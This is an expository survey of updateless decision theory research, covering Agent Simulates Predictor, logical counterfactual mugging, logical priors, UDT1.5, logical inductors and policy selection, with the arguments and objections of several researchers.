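*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* sets out two models in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic and can search proofs of any length. The other can search only up to a fixed length, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can show that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. As in Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm, the agent tries the payoffs from best to worst, starting with $1,001,000.

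In the first model, the agent has the stronger axioms and the shorter search. It can show that the predictor will correctly find out what the agent does. It therefore proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money.

The second model swaps the two sides. The agent can trace the predictor's limited search in Peano arithmetic and prove what the prediction is, and it takes both boxes either way. The predictor finds a short ZFC proof that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

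A commenter pointed out that in the second model, the agent's axioms can't show that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Perhaps an agent with no grounds for trusting the predictor's reasoning *should* take both boxes. The commenter was still troubled that the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing, not that it would yield a million. The swap changes both the agent's computing power and its grounds for trust, so the two models don't show how much of the loss comes from computing power alone.

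Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which trust isn't the problem. A person and an agent that can simulate the person each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The person doesn't understand the agent's algorithm in detail but has heard that it is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and its best response is to write 1, so the weaker player has effectively moved first. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

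### Should a decision theory have to solve it?

In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong asked whether we should expect a good decision theory to do well on this problem. The predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem depends only on what the agent will decide, but in Agent Simulates Predictor it also depends on the agent's algorithm, because the predictor can follow only algorithms below a certain complexity.

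One respondent thought a problem was fair if it captured something about the real world, and saw Agent Simulates Predictor as a simplified version of the bargaining game with the two numbers. Leong replied that the real world can be unfair too: in some games, being known to be too clever gives the other players a reason to get rid of you.

They also disagreed about whether a theory could solve this problem without doing worse on others, and Leong expected that it couldn't. The other person argued that if one theory does well on problems like this and another does well on the rest, an agent following a third theory could work out which kind of problem it faces and use the appropriate one of the two. That seems right if the agent can recognise the problem with little computation. But if recognising a weak predictor takes a long calculation, the agent may already have made itself unpredictable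 by doing it, as an agent does when it runs the T-step predictor.

A third participant had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory, including programs with access to a *halting oracle* (an imaginary device that can instantly determine whether any program ever stops) and single-player games written as trees of moves. None of the classes covered ordinary programs, whose computations take time, and none included Agent Simulates Predictor.

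The best argument that the problem is fair is based on a long series of games. The predictor is a logical inductor, which improves its beliefs with experience, and each player knows what happened in all the earlier rounds. If the agent keeps following the same policy, the predictor eventually learns that policy, whatever the agent's code looks like, so only the policy matters. A T-step predictor that learned in this way would learn that a slow payer does pay, and would stop predicting that it will refuse.

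This defends a predictor that learns, but not one that applies a fixed rule to unfinished runs. Nesov's mugging also happens only once, so the predictor has no earlier rounds to learn from. It might still learn from calculated examples of similar agents, but then its forecast depends on which examples the predictor considers similar.

### The Limited Predictor Problem

The *Limited Predictor Problem* applies the T-step rule to Newcomb's problem. The predictor simulates the agent for N steps. If the agent hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes it will take both boxes. A program that immediately takes one box wins easily. It is much harder to write a general-purpose program that works out in time, from the problem's code, that it should take one box.

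An agent with a halting oracle can do this easily. It hands all its difficult questions to the oracle, which answers instantly, so the agent's running time has a provable limit. If that limit is below N, the oracle can establish that the predictor will predict the agent correctly, and the agent takes one box.

An ordinary program has to search for a proof, and one might expect this to work if N is large enough. It fails if N is also *algorithmically random*, which means that no program much shorter than N itself can generate it. Suppose N is a random number 1,000 binary digits long:

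1. The predictor's code has to contain N, and since N has no shorter description, the code is at least about 1,000 bits long.
2. A proof about what the agent will win has to quote the code of the world it is in, including the predictor. The proof is therefore longer than 1,000 bits.
3. An agent that checks every possible proof in order of length has to go through all the shorter strings first. There are about 2^1000 of them.
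4. N is less than 2^1000, so the predictor stops before the agent has found its proof.

Giving the agent more time by increasing N doesn't help. Doubling N doubles the agent's time, but it also adds one binary digit to the code that the proof must include, which doubles the number of strings the agent has to check before it reaches the proof.

The agent can succeed if N is huge but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents, because the proof can then use the definition instead of the digits. One proposed agent tracks a limit on its own running time and looks for proofs of what it will win if it takes a certain action within that limit. The limit grows doubly exponentially with the length of the proof the agent needs. The agent therefore solves problems in which the predictor's code defines N with three or more levels of exponents, if the proof it needs exists and is short enough.

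The obstacle affects agents that search every possible proof, and a program with better methods might find the argument sooner. But in a mugging with the same kind of predictor, an agent that searched exhaustively before paying would be a slow payer and would lose $50 on average.

### Who gets the money?

Demski's main example of an all-upside case in *Two Types of Updatelessness* was Agent Simulates Predictor. If the agent decides as it would have before computing the prediction, it takes one box and gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The agent itself receives the money, whatever it previously believed about the box's contents.

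In Counterfactual Mugging, the mixed-upside case, the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes exists, and the size of that gain depends on the agent's prior. Two agents with different priors can therefore disagree about whether to pay, and nothing that happens in the case where they are asked to pay will show which of them was right.

A commenter replied that the gain goes to a different possible self in both problems. Suppose the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor has computed that the opaque box is empty. If it would take one box even then, the predictor would have foreseen this, and the calculation would have shown a full box. Choosing one box therefore rules out the situation the agent thought it was in, which the commenter described as destroying the world that this version of the agent is in. In Counterfactual Mugging, however, the agent that hears the request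 exists whether it pays or not.

Demski accepted this description. In all-upside cases, the agent's choice rules out possible worlds in a way that is certain to be an improvement, whereas in mixed-upside cases it is a gamble. Demski added that the two ways of drawing the line might not always agree. A blackmail problem from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how they could disagree, because refusing can rule out the agent's own situation and still be a gamble. A blackmailer starts a program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent sends $1,000. Normally, an agent that would refuse never gets the threat, so refusing rules out the situation in which it has to choose. But suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents that would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 for paying, but an agent that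 refuses after a mistaken threat loses the full million. At an error rate above 0.1%, paying would be better.

Demski thought all-upside cases could have a more objective solution, with good general guarantees, because the agent faces no trade-offs and only needs to recognise the better strategy. An earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, handled only these cases. Demski thought it unlikely that any natural proposal would handle only mixed-upside cases, and found it plausible that an agent needs a separate, rougher method for them. When someone later asked about progress, Demski still used the distinction but had not yet gained much from trying to solve the two parts separately.

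An agent could solve Agent Simulates Predictor perfectly and still refuse to pay in Counterfactual Mugging. Against the T-step predictor, such an agent would choose not to run the predictor and would answer in time, but the predictor would correctly forecast its refusal, and the agent would get $0. To get the $4,950, the agent must also give weight to a case that it knows didn't happen. It can do this for an ordinary coin by using the odds it had before the toss, but for a digit of pi it needs odds from before it calculated the digit, and an agent that calculates quickly may never have had any.

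## Can an agent keep a prior over mathematical facts?

Slepnev suggested that an agent that was never ignorant of the digit could inherit its odds from its creators, who don't know the digit when they write the agent. The agent would then have a *logical prior*, a fixed set of weights over mathematical possibilities that it keeps using even after it has computed the truth. Only one value of the digit is consistent with arithmetic, so the prior must give some weight to theories with contradictions that the creators haven't noticed.

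*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes three attempts in September 2013 to construct such a prior. Most of the ideas came from Slepnev and the theoretical computer scientist Paul Christiano, who built on earlier work by Dai.

### Theories with no short contradiction

Christiano and Benja Fallenstein already had a way to pick a consistent theory at random. The procedure starts with no axioms and goes through every possible axiom in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes the axiom, nothing changes. Otherwise, the procedure adds either the axiom or its negation at random. Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms has some chance of being picked. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) had defined another prior over theories and shown that one can approximate it.

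A prior over consistent theories doesn't help in the mugging, because all those that include ordinary arithmetic prove the same thing about the digit. The workshop participants therefore weakened the test: they would add axioms as before, but check only that the theory was *locally consistent*, meaning it had no short proof of a contradiction. Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" can pass this test even if the digit is odd, because finding the contradiction takes a long calculation.

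The weaker test can leave the procedure unable to add either an axiom or its negation. Suppose "short" means up to 1,000 symbols, and adding some axiom leads to a contradiction in 800 symbols, as does adding its negation. Together, the two arguments show that the theory was already contradictory, but that takes about 1,600 symbols, so the theory had passed the test. This never happens under full consistency, because a theory that contradicts both an axiom and its negation has already failed. The participants considered revising the earlier probabilities, but dropped the idea because they saw no way to guarantee that these would settle rather than oscillate.

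Next they tried scoring complete theories, which label every statement true or false. A theory's *quality* is the probability that it satisfies a randomly drawn local consistency constraint, such as a ban on labelling both a particular statement and its negation true. Consistent theories have a quality of 1, and theories with a few well-hidden contradictions have a quality close to 1. A statement's quality is that of the best theory that labels it true.

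The predictor also needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were different. The participants tried defining "A counterfactually implies B" as true if "A and B" has the same quality as A alone. Roughly, this means that the most consistent theory containing A also contains B. But two theories can tie for most consistent. Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency, so adding either "arithmetic is consistent" or "arithmetic is inconsistent" to it gives a theory of quality 1. Under this definition, Peano arithmetic therefore counterfactually implies both. A predictor using the definition could conclude both that the agent would pay and that it would refuse.

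### Sampling proofs

The third attempt started from the observation that spurious proofs about an action are usually long, because they simulate the whole agent first. One might therefore trust a statement more if its proof is shorter. In a complicated problem, though, all the relevant proofs may be long, so each proof's length has to be compared with the others. Suppose several statements give different payoffs for the same action, and their proofs have lengths L1, L2 and so on. If P(L) is the weight for length L, the first statement gets a probability of P(L1) / (P(L1) + P(L2) + …). If the weight halves with every extra symbol, a proof 20 symbols shorter than its only rival gets about a million times the weight.

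This formula looks like Bayes' theorem, and the participants found a random process under which it is an instance of the theorem. The process generates proofs at random, with a probability that depends on length, and discards the invalid ones. To find out what an action would lead to, it keeps only the proofs that "the agent takes this action" implies a statement of the agent's payoff, and counts how often each payoff comes up. For each action, the payoff probabilities add up to 1. In a consistent theory, the action that the agent actually takes leads to a single payoff with probability 1.

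The process also works in an inconsistent theory, which makes a logical prior possible. If the digit is odd, the theory that it is even can prove that paying earns a million dollars, but only through a long calculation, so the proof rarely turns up in a sample. Most of the sampled proofs are about an ordinary mugging with an even digit. Even if the agent knows that the digit is odd, the theory that it is even keeps its full weight.

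However, the method depends on natural proofs being shorter than spurious ones. In the limited-search version of Eisenstat's later counterexample, the natural proofs are much longer, so sampling would give almost all the weight to the wrong payoff.

### Choosing a program instead of an answer

To apply this to the mugging, the agent gives equal weight to the theory that the digit is odd and the theory that it is even. Paying should then earn the usual $4,950 on average. But if the agent uses the same weights in a straight bet on the digit's parity, it will bet without calculating the digit, the behaviour Slepnev wanted to avoid.

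The solution came from UDT2, a version of updateless decision theory that Dai had described to a private mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Dai's motivating example was a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma between two updateless agents. Agent A has 10^100 steps to decide, and agent B has vastly more. While working out the consequences of each option, B is likely to simulate A, learn A's move, and then defect.

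Dai thought that A should turn itself into another program, K, instead of choosing a move directly. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. If B simulates A, the simulation shows that A becomes K and will defect unless B becomes K too, so B's extra computing power no longer does any harm.

UDT2 therefore chooses among programs the agent could become, not among outputs, and it counts the time spent deciding as part of the choice. A module for mathematical intuition keeps refining its estimates, and the agent interrupts it at intervals to check which program would now be best to become. The agent always has the option of letting the module run a little longer. Dai thought that UDT2 also solved Agent Simulates Predictor, but when he reposted the proposal he wrote that he was not very happy with it. UDT2 has no lasting prior, since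 it acts on the module's estimates at the time the agent picks a program.

Slepnev combined the choice among programs with the weighted theories and called the result UDT1.5, keeping the number low in case it turned out to be wrong. The algorithm needs a program, U, that calculates the agent's payoff, and a list of theories with weights. It then works as follows:

1. For each candidate program B, pick a theory at random according to the weights, and sample a proof from it.
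2. Keep the proof only if it shows what U returns if the agent runs B.
3. Repeat this to estimate how likely each payoff is, and from that the average payoff of running B.
4. Run the best program found and return its output. If the agent has made an observation, pass that to the program too.

In a straight bet at even odds, the best program calculates the digit and accepts only if it will win. The theory that the digit is even has a short proof that the calculation will give an even result, and the theory that it is odd has a short proof that the result will be odd, so the program bets correctly under each theory. A UDT1.5 agent therefore runs this program. In the mugging, the best program pays, whether or not it calculates the digit. The agent chooses the program while still using its creators' odds, so nobody has to tell it which calculations to avoid.

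### What the list of theories assumes

Slepnev claimed success only "given a suitable prior", and much of the difficulty lies in choosing that prior. The algorithm doesn't determine which theories belong on the list, so someone has to decide. If the list contains only Peano arithmetic, the agent gives no weight to the digit's false value and refuses to pay when the digit's true value is the losing one. If the list includes a theory for each parity, the agent pays.

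This approach still treats pi and 0 differently, for the same reason that the rule of trusting the shorter proof does. The theory that 0 is odd contains very short contradictions, so the sampled payoffs would be close to noise. The results become gradually less reliable as the contradictions get shorter, so there is no natural point to stop listing theories.

The list also has to cover in advance the facts that predictors will use. To be uncertain about 1,000 separate yes-or-no facts in every combination, an agent needs 2^1000 theories, or about 10^301. A practical version would need some rule that generates the theories and their weights.

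The weights may not even have their intended effect. UDT1.5 samples from all the theories together and then discards the irrelevant proofs, so a theory in which relevant proofs are common counts for more than its stated weight. In the reward case, a proof about paying has to cover the predictor's forecast as well as the payment, which could make it longer and therefore rarer. Suppose the two theories have equal weight, but such proofs are 1,000 times rarer under the theory in which the agent gets the reward. The algorithm then assigns paying a value of about −$90, and the agent refuses. With these stakes, the agent refuses whenever the ratio is above 100. One could correct this by averaging the payoffs within each theory before applying the weights.

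### Logical inductors

Three years after the workshop, Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to assign probabilities to all mathematical statements at once, without listing the uncertain ones by hand. They define a *logical inductor* in terms of a market. For every statement there is a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of the share on day n is the probability that the inductor assigns to the statement on that day. The definition has three other parts:

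- A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- A *trader* is a program that places orders each day, depending on the prices. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, which ensures that there are always prices at which the market balances. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n.
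- A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not, judging its shares by every assignment of truth values that the published statements still allow.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process has published a proof, each new share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The trader's total profit grows without limit, so a logical inductor has to raise the price. Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices without knowing what the statements mean, for example by buying one share of a statement and one of its negation when the two together cost less than $1.

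A logical inductor's uncertainty about a digit of pi depends on how distant the digit is. An efficient trader can compute the nth digit by day n, so the inductor learns to predict that digit correctly by then. It learns to assign a 10% probability to a 7 when the digit is far more distant, at a position given by an extremely fast-growing function of n.

A logical prior requires odds like these, but the inductor doesn't keep them, because the price of a statement about any particular digit eventually goes to 0 or 1. Stopping the market early would preserve the odds, but the definition doesn't constrain prices on any single day. Every price on day 23 could be zero and the market would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from one bad day.

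Conditioning the finished inductor on a different digit does not recover the lost odds either. Garrabrant and colleagues expect the inductor's beliefs about a falsehood to be reasonable while its refutation is a long way off, but they cannot guarantee this. In the limit, the falsehood has probability zero, so conditioning on it gives no dependable result.

### A universal inductor already knows pi

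An inductor that is given no theorems might stay uncertain for longer. In *Universal Inductors*, Garrabrant defined one to try to make updateless decision theory work for logical facts. A *universal inductor* is a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. If we treat "the nth bit is 1" as a basic statement for each n, the probabilities must form a logical inductor whose deductive process outputs nothing.

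One can then assign a mathematical statement to each bit and condition on the axioms of Peano arithmetic, day by day. This gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, and conditioning the same distribution on the axioms of set theory gives one for set theory. Ordinary logical inductors also allow conditioning, but their early prices may be so incoherent that a conditional probability exceeds 100%. A universal inductor avoids this because it has a proper probability distribution at every stage.

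Garrabrant tried to build an updateless agent on this foundation. One part of the agent proves mathematical facts. A second part, which never sees those facts, chooses a policy that assigns an action to each set of facts the first part might produce. To evaluate a policy, the second part conditions a universal inductor on the event that it chooses that policy. The agent then applies the best policy to the facts it has proved. The idea was that, in the mugging, the second part would still be unsure of the digit and so would choose to pay.

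In the limit, a universal inductor assigns every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that an ideal simplicity-based predictor would assign it. A short program generates the digits of pi, so the whole infinite string has positive probability. A string that matches pi for a long time and then changes needs a more complicated program, because the program has to specify where the change occurs. After enough digits of pi, the inductor will therefore assign high probability to the digits that follow, even if it was never given the axioms of arithmetic.

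To see why, suppose the inductor initially gives the complete binary expansion of pi a probability of one in a million. Every other string first differs from pi at some digit. The probabilities of first differing at each digit add up to less than 1, so the total for all digits after the nth must shrink towards zero as n grows. Once that total is below one in a billion, an inductor that has seen the first n digits of pi assigns at least 99.9% probability to all the later digits matching pi.

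Garrabrant concluded that he had confused two kinds of uncertainty. A universal inductor represents uncertainty about which axioms hold, but an agent facing the mugging needs to be uncertain about what a calculation will return. He had come to think that most of the earlier work on distributions over complete theories was a distraction from the second kind. A commenter replied that nobody had cared about complete theories for their own sake. In the commenter's view, they had been a useful analogy for a while, with an unanswerable question standing in for one that takes a long time to answer.

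In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tried to teach a universal inductor about unchosen actions directly. Traders receive a possible action as an extra input and make separate predictions for each one, which the agent uses to choose. But the scheme scores traders only on their predictions for the action the agent took, so a trader can make absurd predictions about the others without losing money. Benson-Tilsen expected the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals for this or a similar reason, and offered it only as a baseline.

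### Paying only when it helps

In 2018 Alex Appel, who had been discussing the problem with Demski, asked what a universal inductor that already knows the digit would do in the mugging. Appel's version uses a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 1, the predictor gives the agent $2, provided its policy is to pay when told the digit is 0. If the digit is 0, the predictor asks for $1. The agent has seen a long run of earlier digits and uses the inductor's limiting beliefs.

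Let e be the small probability that the inductor gives to the wrong value of the digit.

| True digit | Value of a policy of paying | With e = 0.001 | Value of refusing | Agent's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reward case) | 2(1 − e) − e = 2 − 3e | $1.997 | $0 | Pay if asked |
| 0 (asking case) | 2e − (1 − e) = −1 + 3e | −$0.997 | $0 | Refuse |

The agent's policy is to pay only when the digit is 1, but the predictor never asks for payment in that case. When the digit is 0, the agent refuses and loses nothing. If half of such digits are 1, the agent averages about $1 per game, compared with 50 cents for an agent that always pays. At the usual stakes, the averages would be $5,000 and $4,950, although the agent would refuse only if it were more than 99% sure that the digit was 0.

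Appel called this the best outcome. The agent gives up nothing for the sake of impossible worlds, and it can promise to pay at little risk because it is almost certain that it will never have to.

A commenter objected that an inductor can't predict a digit too distant to compute, and that the logical mugging is supposed to concern questions the agent can't settle in advance. The objection is right about any agent with limited running time. Appel's argument relies on beliefs that a universal inductor only approaches as it runs forever, or at least on an inductor that has run long enough to know the digit. It therefore describes an agent that was never ignorant in the way the problem requires, and leaves open what a weaker agent should want its successor to do.

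### Can the predictor fool an inductor?

An obvious reply to Appel's result is that the digit is 0 in the case the predictor is asking about, so the agent's own calculation should also give 0. The agent wouldn't notice anything wrong and would refuse, so the predictor shouldn't reward it. To model this, the predictor would have to alter the digit inside the inductor, as in Nesov's proposal for altering an agent's code.

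Appel argued that there is no clean way to make the inductor believe a false digit of pi. The inductor's beliefs combine the trades of every efficient program. Some of these programs compute pi by well-known methods, others by methods that nobody has invented yet, and others estimate the digits by random sampling. Some work on encrypted data, so an outsider can't tell what they are computing, and some constantly check themselves and return an error if anyone has changed a bit. A group of traders could even store the digits of pi in the price of an obscure statement for other traders to read. To make all of them agree on a false digit, the predictor would have to falsify everything connected with that digit, then everything connected with those things, and so on through all of mathematics.

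The predictor could instead alter only the obvious computations of pi. Appel describes two inductors that would then fare differently. Suppose the digit is really 1. In inductor A, traders that compute pi in disguised ways hold most of the money, and the predictor's changes miss them. A remains confident that the digit is 1, so it is willing to pay in the predictor's simulation. In inductor B, traders that the predictor does alter hold most of the money, so B becomes confident that the digit is 0 and refuses to pay. A therefore gets the reward and B doesn't, even though both know the true digit and would act the same way in the real world.

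Appel concluded that the problem is unfair because the predictor rewards how the agent thinks rather than what it does. In Appel's view, the predictor tampers with the agent's prior. A person can't reasonably be expected to control what they would do if someone had made them believe the moon was about to hit the Earth. An agent that knew how the predictor would alter it could rewrite itself to pay whenever its beliefs showed signs of those changes, but this would work only if the predictor simulated the rewritten version. Appel saw such tricks as attempts to control the predictor's computation, which don't require the agent to care about impossible worlds. Appel also used an example with an auxiliary bit to argue that an agent gains by first learning everything the predictor will leave unchanged.

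The example of A and B is good evidence against predictors that edit the agent's calculations, but it doesn't show that every logical mugging is unfair. Another commenter on Appel's post described one that needs no editing. At first, nobody can tell whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even, though everyone will be able to compute it later. During this early period, the predictor estimates the probability, q, that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. This is an ordinary conditional forecast, because the predictor doesn't yet know the digit. Later, if the digit is even, the agent gets $10 with probability q. If it is odd, the agent may pay $1 or refuse.

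An agent certain to pay has q = 1 and expects, at the early time, to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50, while an agent certain to refuse expects to gain nothing. The strategy that worked for Appel's inductor fails here. If an agent computes the digit and then adopts a policy of paying only if it is even, the predictor can foresee that the agent will refuse when the digit is odd. That makes q zero, so the agent gets nothing even when the digit is even. To get the expected $4.50, the agent has to pay even after computing an odd digit, using the odds that it and the predictor shared when the predictor made its forecast.

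## How long should the agent think before it fixes its policy?

An agent that has to pay by its earlier odds needs some way of discovering that paying is worthwhile, and trying out actions one at a time won't reveal it. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed this with a game about a secret bit, b, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The agent uses a logical inductor, the market algorithm for mathematical beliefs, and it knows b. The predictor doesn't know b but is otherwise far more powerful. The agent takes either 5 or 10 points, and its total is

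```
U = A + b × 100 × q^1000
```

where A is the number it takes and q is the predictor's probability that the agent would take the 5 if b were 0. The large exponent means that the bonus is close to zero unless the predictor is almost certain. At q = 0.99 the bonus is about 0.004 points, and at q = 0.9999 it is about 90.

This is Counterfactual Mugging with a loss of 5 and a prize of 100. The asking case is b = 0 and the reward case is b = 1. In the asking case, taking the 5 gives up five points for nothing. If the predictor predicts the agent's policy perfectly, the four policies earn the following.

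| Policy | b = 0 | b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 5 if b = 0, and 10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 10 if b = 0, and 5 if b = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

Garrabrant's agent learns to take the 10 every time because it judges each action by the round in which it takes it, and the bonus for taking the 5 when b is 0 arrives only in rounds where b is 1. When b is 0, the bonus is multiplied by zero, so the 10 beats the 5 by five points. When b is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would do if b were 0, so it is the same whichever number the agent takes now, and the 10 again wins by five points. *Exploration*, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability, doesn't change this, because it only shows the agent these same five-point differences. Exploration is the usual remedy for a different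 problem, which arises when an agent relies on a market's estimates. A rich trader can bet that taking the 10 would be worth nothing, and if the agent never takes it, the bet is void and the trader loses no money.

If the agent didn't know b either, it could learn the better behaviour. Taking the 5 would then be worth 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 points on average, compared with 10 for taking the 10, if the predictor could foresee even the agent's random experiments.

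Garrabrant thought the game looked contrived, but that people play versions of it all the time. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have a secret. Poker players do much the same. An agent that hasn't yet learned b, and foresees that it will take 10 either way, would want to bind itself to take the 5 if b turns out to be 0, so it is not reflectively consistent. A Bayesian agent could go back to its prior and choose a policy from there, but a logical inductor has no such prior.

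### Choosing a policy early

It does have earlier beliefs. Demski, posting as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed using the same inductor at two stages. Suppose the agent faces an endless series of problems, and on the nth it has time to run the inductor to day n. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the inductor only to day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. One option is the logarithm of n.
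2. Use the prices on that day to estimate what the agent would get under each of a set of policies. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an action.
3. Adopt the policy with the highest estimate or, occasionally, a random one.
4. Run the inductor on to day n, give its prices to the policy, and do what the policy returns.

In Garrabrant's game, the inductor has learned the first n bits by day n, so on day f(n) it hasn't yet learned the nth. Once its estimates are accurate, they match the averages in the table, and the agent picks the policy worth 57.5. The agent makes this choice without knowing b. It then reads the bit from the later prices, and uses what it knows about b only to choose an action within the policy.

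Exploring among policies also gives better evidence than exploring among actions. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent, and the agent earns a large bonus if the predictor expects it to take the 5. A last-minute random action can't affect that expectation, so taking the 5 looks like a waste every time the agent tries it. Under policy selection, the agent makes its random choice at the early stage. A predictor that can run that stage will see the choice and respond, so the agent learns how predictors treat agents with that policy.

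The early stage usually can't assess the nth problem individually, because a statement that mentions n may be too long for anyone to be trading yet. Instead, it estimates a policy's average performance across all the problems that share that stage. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n rounded down, about a million problems share day 20. The policy can look up the details of the actual problem later. The set of policies also has to grow slowly. If it contains many policies that the market has barely assessed, the one with the highest estimate will tend to be one the market has overrated. Traders can correct this by betting against all the top-rated policies, but they need time. Demski thought some growth rate would work but didn't derive one.

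In the long run, policy selection pays in Counterfactual Mugging with a logical coin whenever the coin is too hard for the early stage to compute, even if the later stage can compute it easily. It also solves Agent Simulates Predictor if the early stage is short enough for the predictor to run. So when the predictor has limited time, the agent has to fix its policy before the predictor runs out of time, as well as before the agent's own calculations reveal the coin's value.

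In the comments on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Paul Christiano asked how policy selection differed from UDT2, Dai's proposal that an agent choose which program to become. Demski replied that policy selection, unlike UDT2, has a precise definition, and that it is only *mostly* updateless; how updateless it is depends on f. Demski didn't expect it to solve anything that UDT2 should get wrong.

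### Too early and too late

The answer now depends on f. The table shows when the early stage ends for three choices of f, and how long the agent must wait before that stage is even moderately well informed.

| f(n) | Early stage when n is a trillion | Value of n at which the early stage reaches day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of n | Day 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Base-2 logarithm of n | About day 40 | About 10^301 |
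| Base-2 logarithm taken twice | About day 5 | 2^(2^1000) |

Suppose the inductor knows about one digit of pi for each day it has run. When n is a trillion, an agent using the square root chooses its policy on day one million, when it already knows the first million digits. It therefore won't pay if the predictor uses one of those digits and the digit is unfavourable. An agent using the logarithm knows only the first 40 or so digits, and pays for nearly all later ones. But it also chooses its policy using the prices on day 40, which may make no sense. They might imply that refusing to pay is worth a fortune, or that arithmetic has a property it can't have.

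Demski considers this a real trade-off. One can always choose a slower-growing f so that the agent pays for easier coins, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies and has to take crazier possibilities seriously. Demski called the method a "dirty trick" because it works if someone chooses f well, but it includes no guidance on how to choose f.

For policy selection to work, the agent sometimes has to fix its policy before it knows whether it exists. In one of Demski's examples, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it unrelated goals. The builder reads its code and switches it on only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but by its own goals, planting them is better than never existing. If it starts with axioms about itself, or with any sense data, it can infer that it exists before it chooses a policy. It then has no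 reason to plant anything, and the builder, foreseeing this, leaves it switched off.

Some problems remain whatever f we choose. In Troll Bridge, which Demski credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, the agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge. If the agent crosses in order to explore, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent can reason that if it had a proof that crossing yields 0, it would cross only to explore, so crossing would in fact yield 0. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing yields 0, so it stops crossing except to explore. A short early stage delays this proof, but f(n) has to keep growing for the agent's beliefs to improve, so the early stage eventually finds it. Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money strongly favoured crossing. Demski answered that this trader would lose all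 its money once the market accepted the proof, at least in a version where prices jump to certainty on proof, but he agreed that someone should check this more carefully.

### Can a rule pick the stopping point?

Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for muggings at the very beginning and decide at once how to respond to any it finds. But the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging. Armstrong also proposed that the agent commit to ignoring the coin's result. Demski accepted that as a special case, but thought that information can't be neatly sorted into facts to ignore and facts to act on. An agent may want to react to a fact in a particular way, and choosing a policy lets it do so. For example, the best policy in Garrabrant's game uses the bit in both cases.

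Richard Ngo asked why the agent couldn't add another layer. It could run the inductor to day f(f(n)), use those beliefs to decide how to use the beliefs of day f(n), and then use those to decide how to act on the beliefs of day n. If f is a logarithm and n is a trillion, the agent makes the first choice on about day 5 and the second on about day 40. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on versions with several layers, agreed that they could help in particular cases. Each layer gives the agent more protection against learning something it would be better off not using. However, the earliest layer now relies on even worse beliefs than before, and those beliefs control every later choice.

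Soto argued that no rule can remove the trade-off in general. A market state that has taken in too little information is chaotic, and one that has taken in too much contains information the agent should set aside. To stop at the right place, the agent would already have to know which information it wants to use. It could know this only by thinking at length, which would mean it had already taken the information in, or by starting, by luck, with the right prior. Soto concluded that one should study human priors and the problems agents actually meet, because no general theorem is available. Demski had likewise suggested following human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An agent that sets aside too much may hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one that sets aside too little may miss valuable chances to cooperate.

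This is a convincing argument against a universal rule, but it gives little indication of how often the exact stopping point matters. Understanding the mugging takes far less mathematics than computing the trillionth digit of pi, and an agent that stops anywhere between the two will choose to pay. If the coin is whether 0 is even, there is no gap, because an agent that understands the offer already knows the answer. The exact stopping point matters for coins between these extremes, where the agent gradually gains evidence about the answer as it thinks.

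Choosing a successor after a short fixed time, as the commenter with the proof-search model suggested, makes f constant. This works for any coin too hard to compute within that time, if the agent's beliefs at that point are sensible. But the early stage then never improves, and the inductor's long-run guarantees never apply to it, so someone has to judge whether those early beliefs are good enough. This isn't a fatal objection for an AI with human builders, though it leaves them to choose the stopping point by their own judgement.

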